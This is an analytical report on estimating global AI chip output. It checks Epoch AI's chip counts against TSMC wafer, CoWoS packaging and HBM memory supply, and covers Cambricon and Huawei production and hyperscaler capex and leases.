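TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers it sells for AI chips, but it does publish how its wafer revenue divides between manufacturing processes. In the third quarter of 2025, its 3 nm process brought in 23% of wafer revenue and its 5 nm process 37%, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Epoch AI divides the revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. For 5 nm in the fourth quarter of 2025:

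$10.08 billion ÷ $17,500 = 576,000 wafers

Epoch AI's price range of $16,000 to $19,000 per wafer would give between 531,000 and 630,000 wafers. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's wafers on these processes, so world supply was about 640,000. The same method gives about 445,000 wafers at 3 nm, including 400,000 from TSMC. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 3 nm shipments that quarter slightly lower, at 385,000. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the two processes total 3.8 million wafers for 2025.

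TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so the packaging estimate relies on analysts' figures for the end of each year:

| Year-end | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000 to 110,000 |

Packaging capacity rose from about 37,500 wafers a month to about 70,000 during 2025. Epoch AI assumes the growth was steady, which gives an average of 53,750 a month, or 645,000 wafers over the year. Multiplying the year-end figure by 12 would give 840,000, which is 30% too high.

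Memory makers rarely report their HBM revenue separately, and none of them supplies the whole market. Epoch AI estimates quarterly supply from one company at a time:

world HBM revenue = company's HBM revenue ÷ company's share of the HBM market

Micron, for example, reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the quarter to August 2025. A 21% market share would imply a total HBM market of about $9.5 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for the third calendar quarter, while a 19% share would imply $10.5 billion. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research. For SK Hynix, Epoch AI first has to estimate HBM revenue from the company's statements about HBM's share of its DRAM sales, such as 40% in late 2024.

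The annual totals are more reliable. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025.

### What a million B200s need

The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each and 192 gigabytes of HBM. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), based on a chip taken from a server, confirms two very large dies and eight HBM stacks.

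A 300-millimetre wafer, with 3 millimetres lost at the edge, has room for about 62 such dies. Epoch AI considers 60% the most likely yield (the share of dies that work). That leaves about 37 working dies, enough for 18.6 GPUs. At $17,000 per wafer, the dies for one GPU cost about $910, close to the $900 in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

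Some chips then fail during packaging, and the dies and memory in them are lost. Epoch AI's range for the packaging yield is 65% to 95%. At 80%, a million working B200s require:

logic wafers = 1,000,000 ÷ (18.6 × 0.8) = about 67,000

HBM = 1,000,000 × 192 GB × $15 ÷ 0.8 = $3.6 billion

Epoch AI estimates that packaging costs about $1,100 per good B200 and that a CoWoS wafer costs $17,000, which implies about 15.5 good packages per wafer. A million B200s therefore use about 65,000 CoWoS wafers.

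| Component | Needed for 1 million B200s | World supply in 2025 | Share of supply | B200s if they used all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm logic wafers | 67,000 | 2.4 million | 3% | 36 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 65,000 | 645,000 | 10% | 10 million |
| HBM | $3.6 billion | $35 billion | 10% | 9.7 million |

The last column shows why a scarce component is a better check than an abundant one. An estimate of 20 million B200s for 2025 would fit easily within the limit set by logic capacity, but there was only enough packaging and memory for about half that many. The number of chips can't exceed the lowest of the three limits, so once that limit is known, the other two don't lower the maximum any further.

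The limit depends on the type of chip and the packaging yield. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so at the same memory price and yield, $35 billion of HBM would be enough for 6.5 million B300s. At a packaging yield of 95%, the HBM limit for B200s rises from 9.7 million to 11.5 million, and at 65% it falls to 7.9 million.

### Matching parts to the right quarter

A chip sold in December contains parts made months earlier. When the supply of parts is growing quickly, comparing the parts needed for December's chip sales with the parts made in December would overstate the supply that was available for those chips.

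Epoch AI assumes that packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip is sold, and it counts the HBM as used at the same time. For logic, it first used a lag of 16 weeks, but its later methodology uses 10, with a range from 8 to 14. The FAQ for the same dataset gives 12. With the 10-week lag, Epoch AI counts a wafer as used when TSMC finishes and ships it, which is when revenue from the wafer enters the supply estimate.

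Suppose Nvidia sells a million B200s evenly over the 13 weeks of the fourth quarter. The lag determines which quarter's supply the 67,000 logic wafers come from:

| Logic lag | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 15,000 | 52,000 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 0 | 62,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 weeks | 0 | 52,000 | 15,000 |

Shortening the lag from 16 to 10 weeks moves 3/13 of the wafers for chips sold in the fourth quarter from the second quarter to the fourth, and leaves the third quarter's share unchanged. With sales growing, this lowers the estimated use of logic wafers in every quarter, because each quarter's use now includes 3/13 of that quarter's chip sales instead of 3/13 of the larger sales two quarters later.

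The lag also affects annual shares. Using a 16-week lag, Epoch AI compared the chips of 2025 with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025, which it approximated as a third of 2024 supply plus two-thirds of 2025 supply. That is about 3.4 million wafers, compared with 3.8 million for calendar 2025. If AI chips used 380,000 wafers, they would account for 11% of the lagged total and 10% of the calendar-year total.

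### What four designers used in 2025

Epoch AI's first analysis found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Its later model matches parts to calendar quarters and gives slightly lower shares:

| Component | Used by the four designers | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 nm and 5 nm | about 380,000 | 3.8 million | about 10% |
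| CoWoS wafers | about 560,000 | 645,000 | 87% |
| HBM | $31.5 billion | $35 billion | 90% |

Nvidia used 69% of the HBM and about 59% of the CoWoS capacity, but Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers together.

The tightest component changed from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but their share then fell to 83–86% as TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% in 2024 to 97% by the end of 2025. Packaging therefore gives the better upper limit on chip counts for early 2025, and memory for the second half of the year.

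Although AI chips used a low share of logic wafers, TSMC's lines were busy making chips for phones and computers, and AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They couldn't get more HBM this way because hardly anyone else was buying it, so increasing the supply required new production lines.

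### Which errors the ceiling would catch

The annual HBM figures allow only a modest overestimate of Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia used 69% of supply and 10% was left over, an estimate of its memory use could be at most 14% higher before the total exceeded 100%. An error that doubled Nvidia's count would be obvious because it would push the total far above 100%.

The ceiling wouldn't have caught the 1.1 million surplus Trainium2s in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate, even if all of them had dated from 2025. Amazon's chips used about 6% of HBM that year, or $2.1 billion. With production of about 1.2 million chips, that is roughly $1,700 of HBM per chip. Another 1.1 million chips would have used $1.9 billion of HBM, raising the four designers' share from 90% to about 95%. Their share of CoWoS would have risen from 87% to about 93%, so both totals would still have been possible.

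An underestimate of the chip count is even harder to detect, because it makes more of the supply look unused. Nvidia's disclosure suggests that Epoch AI's model had missed about 460,000 Blackwells by October 2025. At $3,600 to $5,400 of memory each, they would have needed another $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion of HBM. The estimated supply was large enough to cover this, but comparing it with the chip count would not have shown that any chips were missing.

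### The unexplained remainder

Epoch AI puts whatever the four designers didn't use into a category called "Other", which was about 13% of CoWoS capacity and 10% of HBM in 2025. This category includes other companies' chips, unused capacity, parts in manufacturing partners' stock, and errors in the estimates of supply and demand, so it doesn't measure spare capacity.

Large changes in the remainder can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, it was about $2.65 billion, more than a third of the HBM market. Chinese companies were then reportedly stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them 7 million stacks in December alone. If each held 16 gigabytes at $12 to $15 a gigabyte, they were worth:

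7 million × 16 × $12 to $15 = $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion

That would explain at least half of the remainder. In the next quarter, after the controls began, it fell to about $940 million, or 15% of supply.

Epoch AI also calculates how often its simulation produces an impossible result. For the whole of 2025, the four designers' estimated use exceeds supply in about 5% of draws for HBM and almost none for CoWoS. That doesn't make the chip counts 95% likely to be right, because a draw can pass the test with too few chips, or with too many if it also overestimates supply by enough to cover them.

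The test is also somewhat lenient, because it lets the four companies use all of the world's HBM. Other companies, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, have their own AI chips. If companies outside the four used 5% of the HBM, the real limit for the four would be 95%, and more of the draws would fail.

Quarterly results are less reliable than annual ones. Estimated CoWoS use in the first quarter of 2025 was so close to supply that many draws exceeded it, and the estimate of HBM use in the fourth quarter depends heavily on how Epoch AI dates the parts in Nvidia's inventory. Designers can use memory bought in earlier quarters, so estimated use above 100% of a quarter's supply isn't always an error.

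### How independent is the check?

Chip counts start from designers' revenue, while supply estimates start from the accounts and capacity of other companies. Comparing the two is therefore more informative than making a second estimate from the same revenue, although they share some sources and assumptions.

Epoch AI takes several of its year-end CoWoS figures from SemiWiki, a semiconductor website, and also cites SemiWiki to support its results. SemiWiki puts AMD at 8% of CoWoS demand and Google at 13%, close to Epoch AI's 8.6% and 13%. Epoch AI likewise uses TrendForce both as a source for CoWoS capacity and as a check on HBM shares. TrendForce puts Nvidia at 68% of HBM by value, one percentage point below Epoch AI's figure. If analysts estimate TSMC's capacity partly from what they think Nvidia has ordered, a mistake about Nvidia would affect the estimates of both chip demand and supply.

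JP Morgan's figures are closer to an independent check. The bank estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. For Broadcom in 2025, it estimated 96,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google's TPUs alone. Broadcom's other chips may explain that difference. JP Morgan's method isn't public, so its sources may also overlap with Epoch AI's.

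Memory prices are another weak point in this check, because Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars but starts its demand estimate from gigabytes. At $15 a gigabyte, the four designers used 90% of supply. Epoch AI allows a range of $14 to $17 for the B200's memory. If every memory price in the model changed in proportion, the designers' share would be 84% at $14 and an impossible 102% at $17. An error in price alone could therefore make a correct chip count fail the check or an excessive one pass.

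TSMC's revenue by process, Micron's market total and the TechInsights teardown are the evidence that depends least on chip analysts. TSMC's revenue gives the best-documented supply estimate, but for 2025 it covers the one component too abundant to limit the number of chips. Micron's total matters more for estimating the maximum number of chips, though it is one company's estimate of a market that includes its competitors.

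### Capacity in 2026

Epoch AI's component estimates end with the fourth quarter of 2025, and the CoWoS projection it used for 2026 already looks low. In June 2026, TrendForce (2026) reported an estimate that TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month that year. If capacity grew steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over the year, it would total 1.2 million wafers in 2026, compared with 1.02 million under the earlier projection. The new total is close to the 1.3 million that investors expected in April, according to TrendForce (2026), if the "units" in that report are wafers.

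Packaging subcontractors could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. If their output rose steadily from zero to 55,000 a month over the year, they would contribute another 330,000 wafers. A ceiling based only on TSMC would then be too low, and could lead analysts to reject a correct chip count.

Capacity forecasts have risen as demand has grown. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported an expected 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, about a third below the later midpoint. The broker KGI (2026) has since raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000, while naming land, trained staff and cleanroom construction as constraints. Growth from 14,500 at the end of 2023 to 170,000 four years later would average 85% a year. TrendForce reports that TSMC itself forecasts growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which is at least consistent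 with the analysts' figures.

Estimates of Nvidia's share of this capacity differ. The bank UBS put Nvidia's 2026 demand at 678,000 CoWoS wafers, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. DigiTimes reported bookings of 800,000 to 850,000, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. At 15.5 packages per wafer, these figures imply 10.5 million to 13 million chips the size of the B200.

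Nvidia's sales suggest far fewer chips than its packaging bookings do. Its data-center revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was about $272 billion. If 84% of that came from compute products, it was equivalent to 5.3 million GPUs at GB300 prices, or about 7 million a year. That annual total would need roughly 460,000 CoWoS wafers. Some of the difference could be chips for sale in 2027, and larger Rubin packages would mean fewer chips per wafer. Bookings can also exceed real needs. The semiconductor analyst Rasgon warned in Tom's Hardware that customers hoard chips and order twice when supply is tight, which makes demand look larger than it is. Bookings are therefore better used as an upper limit on production than as a count.

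Memory remained the tighter constraint in May 2026, when Epoch AI described SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as effectively sold out and reported that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which has about 57% of the HBM market, according to the newsletter Memorandum. "Sold out" means that buyers have claimed the planned output, but readers can't infer from it how many gigabytes that is.

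Memory makers can also raise the HBM ceiling by converting lines that make ordinary memory. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as standard DDR5 memory, according to *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026), so each converted wafer yields about a third as many gigabytes. Rising prices also make the dollar total harder to use, because part of any increase reflects higher prices rather than more memory, as with Nvidia's purchase commitments.

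Logic may be the next constraint. AI is set to take 36% of 3 nm capacity in 2026, up from 5% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures reported by TrendForce's news service. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion, and 3 nm provided 33% of its wafer revenue, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). If wafers brought in 85% of total revenue, the earlier method gives:

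$46.7 billion × 0.85 × 0.33 ÷ $20,000 = about 655,000 wafers

That is 64% more than in the last quarter of 2025, although the real increase would be smaller if TSMC had raised its prices. If AI chips took 36% of the wafers, they would use about 236,000, enough for 3.5 million chips a quarter with the B200's die area and yields. Nvidia's Rubin would have to share those wafers with Google's, Amazon's and AMD's 3 nm chips.

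TSMC can't add much 3 nm capacity quickly by building new factories. Its second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional plant in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. If 3 nm wafers become the scarcest component before these plants open, TSMC's quarterly revenue by process will give an upper limit on chip production that depends much less on analysts' capacity estimates.

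## Cambricon and Huawei: one chipmaker that reports units and one that does not

The comparison with packaging and memory supply covers only American chip designers. Epoch AI's sales data also includes two Chinese designers, Cambricon and Huawei. Cambricon, a Beijing company listed in Shanghai, publishes how many units it produces and sells each year. Huawei publishes no such figures for its Ascend chips, and estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips.

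### Cambricon's 2025 sales

Cambricon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), states that the company designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. Its main manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. According to figures Epoch AI took from the report, Cambricon produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, so its inventory rose by 10,237.

Both figures cover all of Cambricon's products, including small, cheap chips for devices outside data centers, known as edge chips. The company's main data-center chip is the Siyuan 590. Epoch AI uses the 2024 figures to estimate the price of an edge chip, then removes edge chips from the 2025 total:

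1. Work back from the growth rates in the annual report. Production grew 409.84% in 2025, so Cambricon produced 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 = 25,042 units in 2024. Sales grew 201.57%, so it sold 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 = about 38,940.
2. Assume that the 25,042 units were all Siyuan 590s and that Cambricon sold them all in 2024. The other 13,900 units sold were then edge chips.
3. Divide 2024 edge revenue of 6.54 million yuan by 13,900, which gives 471 yuan per edge chip.
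4. Divide 2025 edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan by 471, which gives about 7,200 edge chips.
5. Subtract these from 117,436, which leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

Cambricon's data-center products brought in 6.48 billion yuan in 2025, so the average price was about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500. Press reports in September 2025 put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. A slightly lower average is plausible because large customers often get discounts. But the revenue also includes complete servers, so Cambricon may have earned less than 58,800 yuan from each chip itself.

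The result doesn't depend much on the estimated price of an edge chip. If Cambricon had sold no edge chips, the result would be 117,436 Siyuan 590s, only 7% more.

### Testing the 2024 figure

In 2024, Cambricon sold about 13,900 more units than it produced, so at least that many came from older stock. The unit figures alone don't show that all 25,042 units produced that year were Siyuan 590s, or that Cambricon sold them all by year-end.

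Some may have been edge chips, because the production figure covers every product line. Some Siyuan 590s may have stayed in stock until 2025. More than four-fifths of Cambricon's 2024 revenue came in the fourth quarter, according to *24Q4 进入规模落地阶段、落地兑现符合产业规律* (2025), a broker's note. The Guosen Securities analysts 詹 and 李 (2025) report revenue of 1.11 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. With sales rising that fast, Cambricon could easily have finished chips in December and sold them in January.

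Cambricon's inventory at the end of 2024 was 1.77 billion yuan, about 3.5 times the cost of all the data-center products it had sold that year. Some of that inventory could have been finished Siyuan 590s. But Cambricon may also have sold Siyuan 590s that it made before 2024, which would raise the year's sales above 25,042.

The table shows how other assumptions about 2024 would change the results.

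| Siyuan 590s sold in 2024 | Edge chips sold in 2024 | Average price of a Siyuan 590 in 2024 | Siyuan 590s sold in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 16,900 | 53,000 yuan | 108,600 |
| 25,042 | 13,900 | 46,600 yuan | 110,200 |
| 30,000 | 8,900 | 38,900 yuan | 112,800 |

The 2025 count changes by less than 3%, but the 2024 price changes a lot. Epoch AI calculates that the price rose 26% from 2024 to 2025, but the increase would be only 11% if Cambricon sold only 22,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024. Epoch AI suggests that the price rose because Cambricon had given ByteDance, its dominant customer in 2024, a steep discount, and because demand for Chinese chips then increased when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20.

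ByteDance's purchases provide a check on the 2024 figure of 25,042. Cambricon disclosed that one customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its 2024 revenue. Separate reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or about 80% of the 2024 figure.

We can use the same numbers to test the other rows in the table. Cambricon's *2025 年度业绩快报公告* (2026) gives total 2024 revenue of 1.174 billion yuan, so ByteDance paid about 929 million, or 46,500 yuan per chip. That leaves about 237 million yuan of data-center revenue from other customers. Total sales of 30,000 chips seem unlikely, because those customers would have paid only 24,000 yuan per chip, about half of ByteDance's price. Total sales of 22,000 also seem unlikely, because they would have paid about 119,000 yuan per chip, far above any reported market price.

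If Cambricon sold 25,042 chips, its other customers paid about 47,000 yuan per chip, so ByteDance got almost no discount. If the other customers instead paid the 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported in 2025, Cambricon sold about 23,000 to 24,000 chips in total. The assumption about 2024 production therefore seems roughly right, but this depends mainly on the ByteDance figures. They are weaker evidence than a company disclosure, because Cambricon hasn't named the customer and the figure of 20,000 chips comes from press reports.

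### Cambricon's stock and sales in 2026

Cambricon's inventory grew much faster in yuan than in units. 环球网's *寒武纪2025年净利20.59亿元首度扭亏 拟分红6.32亿元* (2026) reports that its value rose from 1.77 billion yuan to 4.94 billion during 2025, which the company attributed mainly to stocking up. If the gross margin is 56%, as in early 2025, a Siyuan 590 costs about 26,000 yuan to make, and the 10,237 unsold units would account for only about 270 million yuan of the 3.17 billion increase.

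Most of the rest was probably materials and half-built chips, which Cambricon doesn't count as units produced. The remaining 2.9 billion yuan would cover the full production cost of about 112,000 Siyuan 590s.

Cambricon's revenue rose 160% to 2.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026). At 58,800 yuan per chip, that equals about 49,000 Siyuan 590s. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 AI chips for the year, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. To reach 300,000, Cambricon would have to sell about 84,000 in each remaining quarter.

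That depends on how many chips its suppliers can make. TrendForce cites reports that Cambricon had supply disruptions in late 2025 and that the Siyuan 690, its next chip, may not be available until the second half of 2026, and then only in limited volumes.

### Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates. Huawei's two main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the more powerful 910C, which joins two 910B dies. The last column of the table uses the ratios that Epoch AI's results imply, about 0.35 H100 equivalents for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

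| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis's count is only 15% higher than Bernstein's but implies about 40% more computing power because more of its chips are 910Cs. Another forecast of 700,000, from Mizuho Securities, also includes the older 910A, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Bloomberg's figure of about 300,000 covers only the 910C, not Huawei's total output.

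Epoch AI stays close to SemiAnalysis's figures because they are much more detailed. But SemiAnalysis published them in September 2025, and Mizuho's forecast dates from May, so neither firm had data for the full year.

### Stockpiled dies and memory

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had a large stock of foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the source of SemiAnalysis's figures, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls.

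That stock could have supplied two years of production. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascends in 2024. If about 50,000 of those were 910Cs, the year's output contained roughly 560,000 dies. The 805,000 Ascends in its 2025 estimate contain another 1.46 million. The total is about 2 million dies, well below the 2.9 million in stock, even without counting any dies from SMIC.

Huawei also used dies from SMIC, but nobody has confirmed how many. If TSMC made the dies for three-quarters of the 805,000 chips, SMIC made them for about 200,000, and the lowest and highest estimates could both be right.

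This explanation works only if the Commerce Department counted chips with Chinese logic dies, whatever memory they used. According to Epoch AI's later analysis of Huawei, even at the start of 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascends. A count of chips with both Chinese dies and Chinese HBM would therefore probably be far below 200,000. A teardown of a 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

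Patel and colleagues reject the figure of 200,000 because SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small share of its capacity. Their argument about capacity holds even under pessimistic assumptions. TrendForce cites a report by the think tank CSIS that SMIC could process only 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, with a yield of about 20%. A wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies of 665 square millimetres, so about 16 would work at that yield. The dies for 200,000 Ascend 910C chips would then take 10% of SMIC's annual capacity, and those for SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 Ascends would take 38%.

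Both estimates were therefore physically possible. The actual number depended on how much capacity SMIC gave to Ascends instead of phone chips and on how much memory Huawei had.

China had obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including the 7 million that Samsung shipped in December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that this was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. If a 910B needs half as many, the Ascends in SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2024 and 2025 would have used about 8 million stacks. The remaining 5 million would be enough for about 600,000 more 910Cs, although packaging failures would have wasted some stacks and other Chinese chip designers would have used others.

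The stockpile therefore makes the higher estimates possible but doesn't confirm them. It also makes Huawei's output in those years a poor guide to what China could produce without foreign parts.

### Huawei's output in 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 as its foreign memory ran out. They thought CXMT could make about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will nearly double its output, to 1.5 million Ascends:

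| Chip | Memory source | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The earlier forecast for Chinese HBM still looks about right. The main difference is Huawei's 950PR, which avoids the shortage by using slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered this option but thought such chips would be unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing the user's input, which depends less on memory speed than generating the answer does.

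The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. This is only partly independent support for Epoch AI's total, because half of that total also comes from a report of Huawei's plans, in this case for the 950PR.

An earlier report points to lower output. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Both the 910C and the 950 use two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of these chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies. Huawei may have since raised its plans, it may have more dies in stock than Bloomberg's figure includes, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high.

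### Effect on the worldwide total

Epoch AI counts a Siyuan 590 as 0.26 H100 equivalents, based on a reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Cambricon's 2025 sales therefore come to about 29,000 H100 equivalents. Other reports give a speed of 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the 8-bit speed is twice that, the total would be about 38,000. The chip's speed is therefore a larger source of error in Cambricon's total than the number of chips sold.

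Cambricon accounted for about 0.3% of the more than 10 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide in 2025, and Huawei for about 5%. Replacing SemiAnalysis's estimate for Huawei with the lowest estimate would reduce the worldwide total by less than 5%.

The choice matters far more for estimates of China's own production. Using the Commerce Department's figure puts Huawei and Cambricon's combined 2025 production at about 100,000 to 180,000 H100 equivalents, while using SemiAnalysis's puts it at about 580,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei, 450,000 to 620,000, excludes even the 390,000 implied by Bernstein's estimate, so it seems too narrow given how much analysts disagree.

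Huawei's computing power should grow more slowly than its chip count in 2026, because a 950 has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million Ascends into 880,000 H100 equivalents, so computing power would rise about 66% from 2025 while the chip count rises 88%. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of its estimates.

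## Buyers' spending, leases and power: from delivered to installed chips

The estimates so far, for both Chinese and American designers, start from the companies that make or supply AI chips. Buyers' accounts offer another way to estimate purchases, and data on power and buildings can help show how many of the chips are running.

### What capital spending pays for

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on assets it will use for years. Meta's was $72 billion in 2025. At $40,000 per GPU, that would buy 1.8 million GPUs, but capex also pays for many other things:

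- Buildings, land and power connections. Epoch AI puts the cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power its computing equipment can draw. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that and construction for $12 billion.
- Ordinary servers and other assets. Amazon has the highest capex of any hyperscaler, but a large minority of it goes on retail infrastructure such as warehouses.
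- Chips from several designers. Google buys Nvidia's GPUs as well as its own TPUs.
- Finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases. One company may add the whole value of such a lease to its capex when the lease begins, while another adds only the repayments.

A company's spending in a given year may also not match the chips it receives or installs that year. A company pays for a building long before it installs chips there, and a buyer with one-year payment terms from Nvidia may pay for its chips a year after it receives them.

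Capex is therefore more useful for checking a chip estimate than as a starting point. Analysts' estimates for 2024 imply that Nvidia's products made up about 30% of Microsoft's and Meta's capex. Epoch AI found that if Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's capex spent on Nvidia's products would have fallen. That seemed wrong for a company that was rapidly expanding its AI capacity, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%.

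Nvidia's data-center revenue was roughly $193 billion in fiscal 2026, so 13% of it is about $25 billion, or 35% of Meta's capex. If 84% of that $25 billion paid for compute products, at $40,000 per GPU, Meta bought about 500,000 GPUs, less than a third of the 1.8 million above.

### From Oracle's spending to a number of chips

Oracle's capex is easier to convert into a chip estimate because the company has said what it covers. Oracle leases its land, buildings and power, and says the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment that earns revenue. Its capex was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025.

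1. Take 85% to 95% as equipment: $30 billion to $33 billion.
2. Take 50% to 80% of that for AI systems: $15 billion to $27 billion.
3. Divide by $50,000 per GPU, which includes its share of the rack and networking: 300,000 to 530,000 GPUs.

If all of these chips were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Oracle bought the equivalent of 740,000 to 1.3 million H100s. The percentages in the second step are a guess, because Oracle has said only that AI isn't the sole source of its cloud growth.

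The low end looks more likely. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's sales that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100 equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. Oracle also bought some older Hopper chips, which provide less computing power per dollar.

Even for a single project, estimating chips from spending can give the wrong count. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that OpenAI uses. That is $100,000 per GPU, about twice the usual price with networking, possibly because the $40 billion includes a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Dividing the total by the usual $50,000 would give 800,000 GPUs, double the reported number.

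### Unfinished projects and leases that have not begun

Companies record buildings and equipment as construction in progress until they are ready for use. A growing balance suggests that more capacity is coming, but it doesn't separate chips from buildings. At the costs above, $12 billion could be either an empty building for a gigawatt of servers or 240,000 GPUs waiting for power in a building that someone else owns.

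Leases can show plans further ahead, because tenants often sign them before the landlord has finished the building. Until the lease begins, the tenant discloses the obligation only in the notes to its accounts. In February 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease commitments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and Microsoft. Leases that hadn't begun made up $662 billion of this, according to GlobeSt, a property news site.

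Those commitments are strong evidence that the five companies plan to expand, but they are hard to convert into capacity. The $662 billion would cover 55 gigawatts if it only repaid landlords' construction costs, at $12 billion per gigawatt, but only 17 gigawatts if it also paid for servers, at a total of $38 billion per gigawatt. Rent also includes interest and profit, and some of the leases may not be for data centers.

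Lease length also changes the total. Hyperscalers now often sign for five years instead of 10 to 15, which makes the commitment for the same building smaller. In return for the shorter term, they may promise to compensate the landlord for lost value if they leave, and accounting rules can let them report that obligation later.

Later in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims* cited a higher total, which Nikkei Asia calculated for the same five companies. Nikkei Asia's total may cover more kinds of contract than Moody's, so the difference between them isn't a measure of growth. Neither total shows how many chips the companies have ordered for these buildings.

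### One chip in several companies' figures

At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 1.02 million H100 equivalents. Adding Oracle's chips there to OpenAI's capacity would count the same chips twice and give 2.04 million.

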